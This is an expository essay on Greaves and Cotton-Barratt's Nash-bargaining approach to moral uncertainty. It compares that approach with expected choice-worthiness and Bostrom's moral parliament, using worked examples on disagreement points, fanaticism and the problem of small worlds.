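# Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining approach to moral uncertainty

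## Moral uncertainty, the standard answer and the moral parliament

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. It differs from uncertainty about ordinary facts, since someone may know everything about how a farm treats its pigs and still not know whether killing a pig for food is wrong. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what such a person should do, given how strongly she believes each theory. Most of their answers draw on decision theory, and a few on voting theory. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, two Oxford philosophers, drew on the economics of bargaining. They treated the theories as parties to a negotiation and used a formula from the mathematician John Nash to determine the outcome.

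In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a person choosing between a meat dish and a vegetarian one. She has 60% credence (degree of belief) that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is morally on a par with cannibalism. She likes both dishes, and if eating meat is fine, she very slightly prefers the meat. What should she order?

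In one sense of "should", the diner should do whatever the true moral theory requires, but that doesn't help her if she doesn't know which theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are interested in another sense, which they illustrate with an example about the weather. Alice packs waterproofs because rain is likely, but the day stays dry. She didn't need them, yet packing them was sensible given what she knew. The diner wants advice of this kind about morality. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that such advice exists. They hold that ignorance of the facts may change what a person ought to do, but ignorance of morality does not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set that dispute aside and ask which rule gives the right verdicts, supposing there is one.

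### Maximising expected choice-worthiness

The most popular rule copies expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty about facts. Write $C_i(a)$ for the choice-worthiness of option $a$ on theory $i$, a number for how strongly that theory favours the option, and $p_i$ for the person's credence in the theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest average,

$$EC(a)=\sum_i p_i\,C_i(a),$$

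and its name is maximising expected choice-worthiness, or MEC.

Suppose the permissive theory scores the meat at 1 and the vegetarian dish at 0, while the strict theory scores them at −100 and 0. Weighted by the diner's credence in each theory, the meat averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4 and the vegetarian dish averages 0, so the diner should skip the meat. The exact figure of −100 matters little, because any wrong more than 1.5 times the size of the small pleasure gives the same answer.

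The best argument for MEC is the analogy between moral and empirical uncertainty. A 40% chance that the meat is poisoned would put anyone off eating it, even though it is probably safe, and it's hard to see why a 40% chance that eating it is gravely wrong should be treated differently. The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to tell apart. Someone who hesitates over eating fish may be unsure whether fish feel pain, or unsure whether their pain matters, and may not be able to say which. If a rule treats both doubts alike, she can apply it without knowing which one she has.

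The problem starts with the figure of 1.5, which compares the size of a wrong on one theory with the size of a pleasure on another. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison, and neither theory contains the conversion rate it requires. MEC needs the theories to share a unit, though not a zero, since adding a constant to all of one theory's scores raises every option's average equally. The unit matters because multiplying the strict theory's scores by a thousandth leaves its rankings of options, and of gambles over options, exactly as they were, yet MEC now implies that the diner should eat the meat.

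*Moral uncertainty*, a 2009 blog post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example of the difficulty of comparing moral theories. Under total utilitarianism, we should maximise the sum of happiness, and under average utilitarianism, happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might add 5 units to the total and take 2 off the average. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, one should create the person at any credence in the total view above 2/7, or about 29%. But in a fixed population of 1,000, raising the average by one unit means raising the total by 1,000, so someone could instead count one unit of the average as 1,000 units of the total. The required credence is then 99.75%. Both theories are about as precise as moral theories get, and both are concerned with happiness. There is even less basis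 for comparing a theory of rights with a theory of welfare.

The other standard objection to MEC is fanaticism, which means that a theory with tiny credence can determine the choice because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Even if the diner's credence in the strict theory is only one in a million, that theory still determines what she should eat, provided that the wrong, according to the theory, outweighs the pleasure by more than about a million to one. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take no side.

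### Following one theory, or rescaling them all

A simple way to avoid exchange rates is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended this approach, known as "my favourite theory". Under this rule, the diner should eat the meat. Because the rule depends only on credences, not on stakes, the same would be true if her credences were split 51% to 49%, no matter how wrong eating meat is according to the other theory.

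The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the diner's 60% consists of 30% in the view that animals have no moral standing and 30% in the view that they have some, but that painless killing does them no harm. Her largest single credence is now the 40% in the strict theory, so under the rule she should refrain from eating meat, even though her beliefs about it have not changed.

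People want a rule that responds to stakes without needing to compare them across theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the tension between these aims. On the face of it, responding to stakes is the same thing as comparing them across theories.

Normalised MEC tries to get round this by manufacturing the exchange rate. It rescales each theory's scores so that all theories have an equal spread, and then takes the weighted average as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the approach "structural", because the comparison comes from the shape of each theory's scores and not from anything the theories tell us about one another. The spread may be the range from best option to worst, as Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000, or the variance, which Cotton-Barratt favours in joint work with William MacAskill and Toby Ord. With the range, the rescaled score is

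$$\hat C_i(a)=\frac{C_i(a)}{\max_b C_i(b)-\min_b C_i(b)}.$$

If the dinner's two options are the only ones considered, each theory's range becomes 1 and eating the meat wins by 0.6 to 0.4. This loses all the information about stakes. Measuring the range over a wider set of options restores it. Suppose the difference between the two dinner options is a hundredth of the permissive theory's full range and half of the strict theory's. The comparison is then 0.6 × 0.01 against 0.4 × 0.5, so the diner refrains. Stakes are now measured relative to each theory's own full range, which is a weaker notion than MEC's but needs no outside exchange rate.

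The drawback is that the choice of options to measure over now matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who hands out philanthropic grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, the local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and migraine research that injects rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last two apply range normalisation with credence split evenly between the two theories.

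| Application | All animals count | Only humans count | Average, three applications | Average, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | −0.36 |

Under normalised MEC, Abdullah should fund disease eradication before the rat experiments are proposed, but cash transfers afterwards. The recommendation changes even though nobody would fund the experiments, which are worse than cash transfers on both theories. Their score of −50 widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70, so the differences between the other options on that theory count for less after normalisation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier, the options that cannot be improved for one theory without making them worse for another.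 This excludes the rat experiments from the calculation. With that repair, normalised MEC is a serious rule, and they use it as their main standard of comparison for bargaining.

### Bostrom's parliament

Bostrom described the moral parliament in a post on the blog Overcoming Bias on 1 January 2009. He was working on a paper about moral uncertainty with Ord, and reported that, apart from some tricks for special cases, the best they had was a metaphor. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and one should do what the parliament decides.

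The moral parliament is attractive because a small party can bargain, giving way on matters it cares little about in return for support on the one it cares about most. Bostrom gives the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. He expected this person's parliament to choose a mostly selfish life with some concessions on the matters most important to utilitarianism, perhaps a share of income for research on existential risks. Utilitarianism would have no influence under my favourite theory, but it might well determine every choice under MEC, given how much utilitarians think is at stake in the survival of humanity.

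Under a plain majority vote, a party with 51 seats out of 100 would have no reason to bargain with anyone. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that the parliament will pick its action by lottery, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes, which makes every vote worth having. In fact, the action with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

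The device is clever but slightly unstable. Delegates who believe a lottery will decide the outcome see no point in voting together, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. Suppose 89 delegates think it vital to avoid option X but care little which of nine alternatives is chosen instead. They may split their votes so that each alternative gets about ten, and X then wins with eleven.

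In a later comment, Bostrom wrote that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had not fully specified what this rules out. They also had not defined who sets the agenda, and he called the proposal "far from a complete formal model". These gaps matter because threats and control of the agenda settle much of what passes in a real legislature. Newberry and Ord (2021) eventually filled in the model with a particular voting rule in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, but others had tried to complete it before then.

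### The LessWrong thread

On 26 September 2014, Daniel Dewey started a LessWrong discussion titled *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. He wanted to see whether a crowd could formalise the parliament by collaborating online, as mathematicians had in the Polymath projects.

One commenter objected with what amounts to an abstract version of the meat case. The parliament has only one decision to make, between A and B. One theory holds that A is vastly worse than B, and another, slightly more probable, holds that A is a tiny bit better. The first theory's delegates have no other decisions on which to trade votes, so the parliament chooses A. The commenter thought that ruling out such cases seemed wrong, since a person might face one important choice on her deathbed. The commenter found it more promising to make the procedure sensitive to how strongly the delegates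 feel.

Another participant, evidently Cotton-Barratt since he mentions his paper with Ord and MacAskill, raised a different problem. A parliament that meets afresh for each choice can have cyclic preferences. If three equally probable theories rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. He favoured having the delegates settle a policy for all possible decisions before they learn which one they face.

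The most relevant proposal came next, from a commenter who argued that if good-faith bargaining is the core of the parliament, one should start with models of bargaining rather than voting. The obvious candidate, the commenter said, was the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Applying it requires knowing how strongly each theory prefers one option to another, but not comparing those strengths between theories. The commenter also pointed out that moral theories have no natural disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Someone replied that this could be a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to one's credence in that theory. Other suggestions included the worst outcome for each theory and the conduct of a typical person. All three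 ideas have close counterparts in the 2019 paper.

Cotton-Barratt, posting as owencb, also tested whether the bargain was equivalent to normalised MEC. In his example, the decision-maker will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, at even odds. Theory I ranks A above B and C above D, and gives the first choice twice as much weight. Theory II ranks B above A and D above C, and gives the second choice twice as much weight. The natural trade is A and D. As credence in Theory I grows, any normalisation that treats the two theories alike selects D until that credence reaches two thirds and C after that. Cotton-Barratt found that at a credence of two thirds, the Nash solution, with the lottery as disagreement point, is a gamble that yields D three times out of four. At 70%, it still gives C a probability of only 0.325, whereas normalised MEC picks C outright. This toy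 case, posted in Dewey's thread five years before the paper, showed that the two rules are distinct.

### The paper and its two verdicts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dated their text 9 August 2019. According to a note on the first page, Cotton-Barratt had the idea of applying the Nash solution to moral uncertainty and the hunch that it would give distinctive results in cases such as splitting a charitable budget, while Greaves led the rest of the investigation and the writing.

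The 2019 text never mentions a parliament. It introduces bargaining as an alternative to decision theory and voting theory, and the authors write that to their knowledge nobody had yet explored it for moral uncertainty, which is fair as a remark about the academic literature. A month later, richard_ngo (2019) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for a proper treatment of Bostrom's idea in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, and a user called trammell pointed to the paper, then under review, as a formalisation of it. The question linked to slides by Greaves with the file name "parliamentary-model", so Greaves had probably been thinking of the work in those terms for a while.

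In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because its advice changes with how one divides up a decision and because it ranks a coin flip as highly as a real compromise. They add that the matter is not clear-cut, and that the best hope for resisting their conclusion lies in concerns about fanaticism.

The revised version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 and puts the parliament first. In the abstract, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) credit the idea to "Nick Bostrom and others", call it extremely underspecified, and offer their model as one way of making it precise, without the voting. They report that the model does much of what people hoped a parliament would do, and that normalised MEC does too. It now seems to them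 "an open question" which of the two is better.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give no reason in the abstract for the softer verdict. The shift is smaller than it may look, since they already treated normalised MEC as the main rival in the 2019 text and hedged their conclusion. Still, the 2019 version tentatively favoured MEC and the later one favours neither approach, so anyone citing their view needs to say which version they mean. The Global Priorities Institute, Greaves's base at Oxford, lists the paper as Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, and notes its publication in the journal. In 2025 the page still carried the 2019 abstract, which favours MEC, so readers could easily mistake the earlier verdict for the published one.

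## How the bargaining model works

In economics, a bargaining problem arises when two or more people could all gain by cooperating but disagree about how to do so. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives the example of Bill and Jack, who can swap possessions but have no money. Nash gives each object a value to Bill and a value to Jack, and works out that Bill should trade his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, while Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. That leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, and no other deal brings the product of their gains above 12 × 5 = 60.

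Nash multiplies Bill's gain by Jack's because a sum would depend on how their units compare, and he treats the units as arbitrary. If all of Jack's values were a hundred times larger, a sum would favour deals that suit Jack, but every product would grow a hundredfold and the same deal would win. Moral theories raise the same difficulty, since a sum of their gains would also depend on arbitrary units.

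### The parts of the problem

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put moral theories in the place of Bill and Jack. Their model has five parts:

- the theories $T_1,\dots,T_n$ in which the person has some credence;
- a set $A$ of options, including lotteries between options, such as tossing a coin to choose between two dinners;
- a choice-worthiness function $u_i$ for each theory, which gives every option a number;
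- the credences $p_1,\dots,p_n$, which add up to 1;
- a disagreement point $d=(d_1,\dots,d_n)$, which records how choice-worthy the outcome would be on each theory if the bargaining failed.

With two theories, one can plot each option as a point on a graph, with its choice-worthiness on the first theory along one axis and on the second theory along the other. A lottery between two options falls on the straight line joining them, so the set of points is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents. The Pareto frontier is the upper right-hand edge of this set, and convexity ensures that only one point on it has the highest product of gains.

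Lotteries fall on straight lines only if each theory values a gamble at the average of its possible results. If a theory scores one option at 8 and another at 4, it must score a 50% chance of each at 6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore assume that every theory obeys expected utility theory when the facts are uncertain. This assumption excludes theories with cyclic rankings and theories that judge a gamble by its worst possible result. Lloyd argues in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that it also excludes theories that give bad outcomes extra weight, and a form of deontology (an ethics of duties and prohibitions) on which risk changes what kind of act a person performs.

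Someone with even a little credence in such a theory can't apply the model at all, which Lloyd counts as a significant disadvantage. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that the assumption is awkward and say they don't know how to remove it, but they point out that MEC has the same problem. That seems right, so the restriction is no reason to go back to MEC, though it is a reason to want an approach more general than either.

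### Nash's axioms

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that any reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, carry the four conditions over to moral theories:

1. Pareto optimality: no available option is better than the chosen one on some theory and at least as good on every other.
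2. Symmetry: if the theories are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
3. Scale invariance: rewriting one theory's numbers in different units, or from a different zero, leaves the choice alone.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that would not have won leaves the choice alone, provided the disagreement point stays where it was.

The proof sets the disagreement point at zero and chooses each theory's units so that the option with the highest product of gains is at (1, 1). No option's gains can then sum to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that option and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical region whose upper edge is the line where the gains sum to 2. If every point in that region were available, (1, 1) would be the solution by symmetry and Pareto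 optimality. By the independence condition, removing the extra options doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

The independence condition is important here, and it is the one that people dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an objection from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who suggested that the best result a party could hope for might properly affect what it settles for, even if it never gets that result. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) use a different set of four axioms to derive a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave this alternative aside, so their results concern Nash's solution and not bargaining in general.

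### Adding credences

Symmetry is unsuitable for moral uncertainty, since a theory with 90% credence should count for more than one with 10%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the asymmetric version of the solution, which raises each gain to the power of the credence:

$$\text{choose the } a\in A \text{ that maximises } \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}.$$

Only options at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory are eligible.

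Lloyd complains that the choice of the asymmetric version is not well justified. Economists often justify unequal exponents by the bargainers' patience, because someone who can wait longer gets better terms, but moral theories aren't patient or impatient. Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) offers better support. It shows that the asymmetric solutions are exactly those that come from applying the symmetric solution to copies of the original players. Credences of 60% and 40% therefore work like three delegates for one theory and two for the other, all bargaining as equals, which is close to Bostrom's allocation of seats.

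The other result is in Anbarci and Sun (2012), *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*. Suppose a lottery gives one of two parties its best feasible outcome and leaves the other at its disagreement value. Anbarci and Sun prove that the Nash solution whose exponents equal the parties' chances of winning is the only solution that satisfies the independence condition and always gives both parties at least their expected value from this lottery. Anyone who thinks that 30% credence should guarantee a theory at least the value of a 30% chance of its best feasible outcome therefore has a reason to use credences as exponents.

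The formula also avoids two problems with the older rules. Suppose someone multiplies all of theory 2's numbers by a positive constant $k$ and adds $c$. The constant $c$ cancels, because it appears in both the option's score and the disagreement value, and the gain becomes

$$\bigl(k\,u_2(a)+c-k\,d_2-c\bigr)^{p_2}=k^{p_2}\bigl(u_2(a)-d_2\bigr)^{p_2}.$$

The factor $k^{p_2}$ is the same for every option, so it doesn't change their ranking. But under MEC, dividing the strict theory's numbers by a thousand was enough to make meat the diner's best option again.

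Splitting a theory into two identical copies changes nothing either. If a theory with 60% credence and gain $g$ becomes two copies with 30% each, the copies together contribute $g^{0.3}\times g^{0.3}=g^{0.6}$ to the product, just as the original did. My Favourite Theory failed this test when the diner divided her permissive view in two.

### Two options, then three

Take two theories that disagree about two options, and let the disagreement point combine the worst available result on each theory. One can then choose units so that the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the disagreement point is (0, 0). A lottery that gives the first option with probability $\lambda$ yields gains of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If the first theory has credence $p$, the task is to maximise $\lambda^{p}(1-\lambda)^{1-p}$, or equivalently its logarithm. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

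$$\frac{p}{\lambda}-\frac{1-p}{1-\lambda}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=p.$$

Each theory's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The diner, with 60% credence in the permissive view, should choose at random, with a 60% probability of eating the meat. The comparison with cannibalism no longer affects the result, because with only two options there is no third one on the strict theory's scale to compare the wrong of eating meat with.

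A third option can change this completely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add a compromise at (0.7, 0.7), which gives each theory 70% of what it could have had. They state that the compromise beats every other option and lottery when the first theory's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. To see why, consider a lottery that gives the compromise with probability $t$ and the first option otherwise. Its gains are $1-0.3t$ and $0.7t$, and the same calculation gives

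$$t=\frac{1-p}{0.3}.$$

At $p=0.7$ the formula gives the compromise a probability of 1, so it is chosen with certainty. At lower credences the formula gives a value above 1, which can't be a probability, and the compromise remains the best choice until $p$ falls below 0.3. Below that, lotteries between the compromise and the second option are best.

Range-normalised MEC gives the same result over the whole interval. Both theories already have a range of 1, so the three options average $p$, 0.7 and $1-p$, and the compromise has the highest average whenever $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

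Outside that interval the two rules choose differently. At a credence of 0.9, normalised MEC scores the first option at 0.9 and the compromise at 0.7, so it chooses the first option. The Nash solution is a lottery that gives the first option a probability of two thirds and the compromise one third. Under an average, a lottery can tie with the best pure option but never score higher. The Nash product is curved, so a lottery can score higher than any pure option, which amounts to an aversion to moral risk.

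The Nash solution can also be written as a weighted average, with theory $i$'s numbers multiplied by $p_i$ and divided by its gain at the solution. At the compromise both gains are 0.7, so the theories' units count equally, as they do under range normalisation. At 0.9 credence the gains are 0.9 and about 0.23, so a unit on the less credible theory counts nearly four times as much, before weighting by credence. The exchange rate between the theories' units therefore depends on the solution itself, and it favours the theory with the smaller gain.

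### What happens if the theories don't agree

Bill and Jack have an obvious disagreement point, since without a deal they each keep their own things. Moral theories have no obvious equivalent, so one has to be chosen. The choice matters because the disagreement point limits which options are eligible, and because a party that would lose little if talks broke down has a stronger bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates.

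One possible disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, which combines the lowest score on each theory, even if no single option scores lowest on all of them. Another is the random dictator point, a lottery over the theories' favourite options, weighted by credence, which someone had proposed in Dewey's thread. The disagreement point could also be chosen without using the theories' rankings of the options. For example, it could be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

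The anti-utopia and random dictator disagreement points give the same answer with the two options above, but they may give different answers with three. At 0.9 credence in the first theory, for example, moving from anti-utopia to random dictator cuts the compromise's probability from 33% to about 16%. The random dictator point is also not well defined when two options tie for best under one theory but differ in value under another.

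Lloyd also worries that a theory can get less money because it is cautious about gambles, and he sees no reason why it should. In his example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory favouring global health charities and 40% in one favouring future generations. The health theory is cautious about gambles and scores a share $h$ of the money at $\sqrt{h}$, while the other theory scores it at $1-h$. Under the random dictator point, health has a 60% chance of getting all the money, which is worth 0.6 on the health theory, the same as 36% of the money for certain. The health theory's delegate would therefore accept anything above 36%, and the bargain gives health only about half. If both theories were neutral about risk, health would get 60%. The random dictator point is not the only cause, since the health share falls to about 43% with anti-utopia.

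Using doing nothing as the disagreement point can skew a bargain even more. Suppose that for the diner, doing nothing means going without dinner. On the permissive view, hunger is much worse than missing the slightly nicer dish, so put the meat at 1, the vegetarian dish at 0 and no dinner at −9. On the strict view, hunger matters little compared with eating the meat, so put the meat at 0, the vegetarian dish at 1 and no dinner at 0.9. The strict theory's delegate can threaten to walk away because it would lose almost nothing, and the Nash solution is the vegetarian dish for certain, even though the permissive view has 60% credence. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, the diner would have a 60% chance of meat.

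Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that, because talk of theories bargaining is only a metaphor, one may look for a disagreement point that makes the rule give satisfactory verdicts. In the 2024 version, they also ask that it be "reasonably simple and elegant". Kaczmarek and colleagues object that this makes the disagreement point a free variable, constrained only by the verdicts it produces. In their own model, each theory owns a share of the person's resources, and those shares determine what happens if the theories reach no deal.

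If the disagreement point is chosen to fit our intuitions about cases, the bargaining model does little to explain why those intuitions are correct. This is a good objection, but it does not favour normalised MEC, whose proponents must also choose whether to equalise ranges or variances, and over which options. A proponent of either rule can still be held to one choice across all cases, which at least prevents her from adjusting it each time she dislikes the answer.

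### The grant-making case again

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use Abdullah's grants to argue for one way of choosing the disagreement point. His applications score (10, 10) for cash transfers, (20, 0) for vegan leaflets, (15, 9) for disease eradication and (−50, 0) for the rat experiments, where the first number is the score on the theory that counts all animals and the second is the score on the theory that counts only humans. The calculations below are an illustration based on these scores, with credence split equally between the two theories. Equal credences give equal exponents, which don't affect the ranking, so the calculations use plain products.

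Before the rat experiments are proposed, the worst available scores on the two theories are 10 and 0. Disease eradication has gains of 5 and 9 over these scores, for a product of 45. The other two applications each have a gain of zero on one theory, so their products are zero, and no lottery has a product above 45. Once the rat experiments are an option, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Cash transfers now have gains of 60 and 10, for a product of 600, and disease eradication has gains of 65 and 9, for a product of 585. Abdullah should therefore switch to cash transfers, as he should under range-normalised MEC.

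The disagreement point has moved here, so this does not breach the independence condition, which applies only when that point stays fixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a good rule should at least ignore Pareto-dominated options (those off the Pareto frontier). This demand is weaker than Nash's full independence condition and isn't open to the same doubts. They therefore favour taking the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier, which keeps the disagreement point at (10, 0) whether or not anyone proposes the rat experiments. The same restriction repairs normalised MEC, so they rate the two rules as roughly equal on this count.

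| Disagreement point | Scores | Nash solution with all four applications |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of all the applications | (−50, 0) | Cash transfers |
| Worst on the Pareto frontier | (10, 0) | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | Disease eradication with probability 7/9, vegan leaflets with 2/9 |
| Funding nothing, if that scores zero on both theories | (0, 0) | Disease eradication |

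The repair doesn't help when an extreme proposal lies on the frontier. Suppose someone submits a fifth application, for a campaign to end all medical research on animals, and it scores 21 on the theory that counts all animals and −40 on the theory that counts only humans. Nothing dominates it, since no other application scores as high on the first theory. The worst scores on the frontier become 10 and −40. Vegan leaflets now have gains of 10 and 40 above these, for a product of 400, while disease eradication has gains of 5 and 49, for a product of 245. Abdullah should therefore fund the leaflets, even though the campaign itself cannot win. Under normalised MEC, measured over the same frontier, the choice also changes from disease eradication to the leaflets.

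## High stakes, fanaticism and the size of the decision

When the diner has only two dishes, the bargain gives her a 60% chance of eating meat, whether eating meat is comparable to cannibalism or to bad table manners under the strict theory. Yet Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe their model as somewhat sensitive to stakes. They can say this because "high stakes" has two meanings.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses in which a choice can have high stakes. In the intertheoretic sense, the choice matters more on one theory than on another, a comparison that requires a common scale. In the intratheoretic sense, it matters more than most other choices on the same theory. For example, a utilitarian can say that how to use a million dollars matters far more than most decisions, without any view about how other theories measure value. The Nash solution responds only to intratheoretic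 stakes, and only when there are more than two options.

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that the well-off must give most of their spare wealth to the poor, and in Dudeism, a jokey religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which tells people to take it easy. Baker thinks she should put much more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. He is criticising normalised MEC, which gives the two outlooks equal influence, and he suggests that a theory with a different structure might do better. The Nash solution has a different structure but does no better here, because multiplying all of Singer's numbers by a thousand leaves the bargain unchanged.

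### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the model with the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can either kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while the common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. The table lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

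| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The donation makes a difference of 19 points on utilitarianism and the killing a difference of 1, while on common sense these numbers are reversed. The natural trade is for each theory to decide the choice that matters more to it, so Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction.

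If Jenny treats both choices as one decision with four options, the bargain gives that result. The worst score on each theory is −10, so with anti-utopia as the disagreement point, the trade gives each theory a gain of 19, for a product of 361. Following either theory on both choices gives a product of zero, and no lottery gives a product higher than 361. The trade remains the Nash solution for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

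Now suppose that Jenny takes the choices one at a time. The theories disagree about which of the two options is better in each choice, so the bargain each time is to toss a fair coin. The four combinations become equally likely, and the average score is 0 on both theories, although she could have scored 9 on both. A quarter of the time, Jenny kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which both theories rank far below the trade. Her beliefs and circumstances are the same as before, and only the way she divides up the decision has changed.

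The Nash approach faces the problem of small worlds. In decision theory, the most fundamental description of someone's situation is a single choice among plans for everything she might ever do. Nobody can work with a description that large, so a usable rule has to give roughly the right answer when people apply it to smaller decisions. There is no uniquely correct way to divide a life into smaller decisions, so the rule should also give consistent answers across many different ways of dividing it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash approach fails this test, because its advice can change with the size of the decision, and any size short of a plan for everything seems arbitrary to them.

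MEC passes the test if it has a fixed exchange rate. Suppose one point on utilitarianism is worth one point on common sense. Letting the two die then beats killing the one by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9, and funding the work on extinction beats helping the homeless by the same amount. Jenny can make the two choices in different years and still end up with the trade, as long as both theories treat the choices as separable, meaning that how good one choice is doesn't depend on the other.

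### Can Jenny just decide on both at once?

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a non-arbitrary stopping point. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant for someone trying to decide what to do, so her options should be the plans she can decide on now. They call this "decisionism". Almost nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone in Jenny's position can decide now on any of the four combinations. She should therefore treat the four combinations as options in a single decision, and the bargain then recommends the trade.

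Decisionism gives the right answer for Jenny, and it explains why the answer changes if she doesn't know that the second choice is coming. Advice for people who lack information always depends on what they know. It is less clear how much her plan should cover. Jenny could also decide now about next year's donation and whether to eat meat, and each addition gives the theories' delegates something new to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues give no exact account of what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and say only that they are cautiously optimistic. Newberry and Ord worry less about the same problem in their parliament, and recommend using common sense to judge which decisions to put before it.

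Bargaining again partway through the plan can also undo it. Suppose Jenny settles on the trade in the morning, lets the two people die at noon and is due to make the donation in the evening. By then only two options are left, and a new bargain would result in a coin toss. To get the result that is better according to both theories, she has to treat the morning's plan as binding.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects to binding plans of this kind. He sees no reason why a plan made at one privileged moment should govern later choices, or why options no longer open should affect what someone does now. His objection seems weaker against a bargain than against the rules he discusses. Utilitarianism has already accepted the two deaths at noon in return for common sense giving up its preference about the donation, so reopening the deal in the evening would defeat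 the purpose of bargaining. But he also points out that a binding plan can require someone to ignore new moral evidence. If Jenny reads something in the afternoon that nearly convinces her of common-sense morality, it is hard to say why her credences from the morning should still decide where the money goes.

### Does normalised MEC avoid the problem?

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt wrote that the problem of small worlds has "no direct analog" for MEC, and gave this as one of two reasons for preferring MEC. The claim holds for MEC with a fixed exchange rate, but the main alternative they compare with bargaining is normalised MEC, which calculates its exchange rate from the available options. If Jenny normalises each choice separately, each theory has a range of 1 both times, and at equal credence all her options tie. She is then permitted to kill the one and help the homeless, the combination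 that scores −9 on both theories. With 51% credence in utilitarianism, she should follow it on both choices, so there is no trade between the theories.

Gustafsson gives a case where the damage doesn't depend on a tie. Someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will move her to 60–40 in favour of one, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a partisan option, which scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both. With only two options, range normalisation makes the difference between them the same size on each theory, so she picks the partisan option. But if a theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so her policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. Always choosing the safe option would have scored 4 on both. Normalising by variance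 leads to the same mistake.

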